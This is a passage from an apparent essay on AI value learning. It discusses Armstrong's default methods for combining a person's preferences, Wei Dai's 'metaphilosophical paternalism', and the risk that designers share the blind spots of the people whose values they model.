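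Armstrong compares his default to a first design for a Formula One car, with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, which he expects an AI to complete and change a great deal. The default combines preferences in two ways, the sum and the smoothed minimum, because these seem the most salient to him. He thinks that starting this way is more likely to turn a bad outcome into a good one than the reverse. That is plausible, but his default methods will still apply to people who have no meta-preferences about sums and minimums.

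Wei Dai wanted designers to protect people from their own bad methods of reasoning about values, which he called "metaphilosophical paternalism". He argued that if moral realism or certain forms of relativism are right, a terrible outcome can't be avoided without it, and he noted that Armstrong's scheme doesn't include it. The scheme does override people in smaller ways. It discounts their views about extreme situations even when they feel certain, and Armstrong asks designers to keep assumptions like this one separate from the person's own.

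Designers can't avoid the responsibility by leaving these questions to a more capable AI. In another online discussion, one participant thought it plausible that there is no correct way to do philosophy, and that people make up their methods based on their background and surroundings. Another replied that this would make it more important for people to decide which methods they endorse before delegating to agents smarter than themselves. If the second participant is right, an AI left to choose the methods would choose them based on whatever its designers had already built in.

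Designers' meta-preferences can be absent, ignorant or a product of wording as easily as anyone's. The designers may also share the person's blind spots, particularly if they come from the same society. In the example of ten omitted values, six remained after one check, and the person couldn't express five of them. Designers from a different background might recognise three of those five, while designers much like the person might recognise none. It would help to mark every point where the function relies on the default because the person had no answer. A brother or an old friend could then look at those points first, since they may know what the person would miss.
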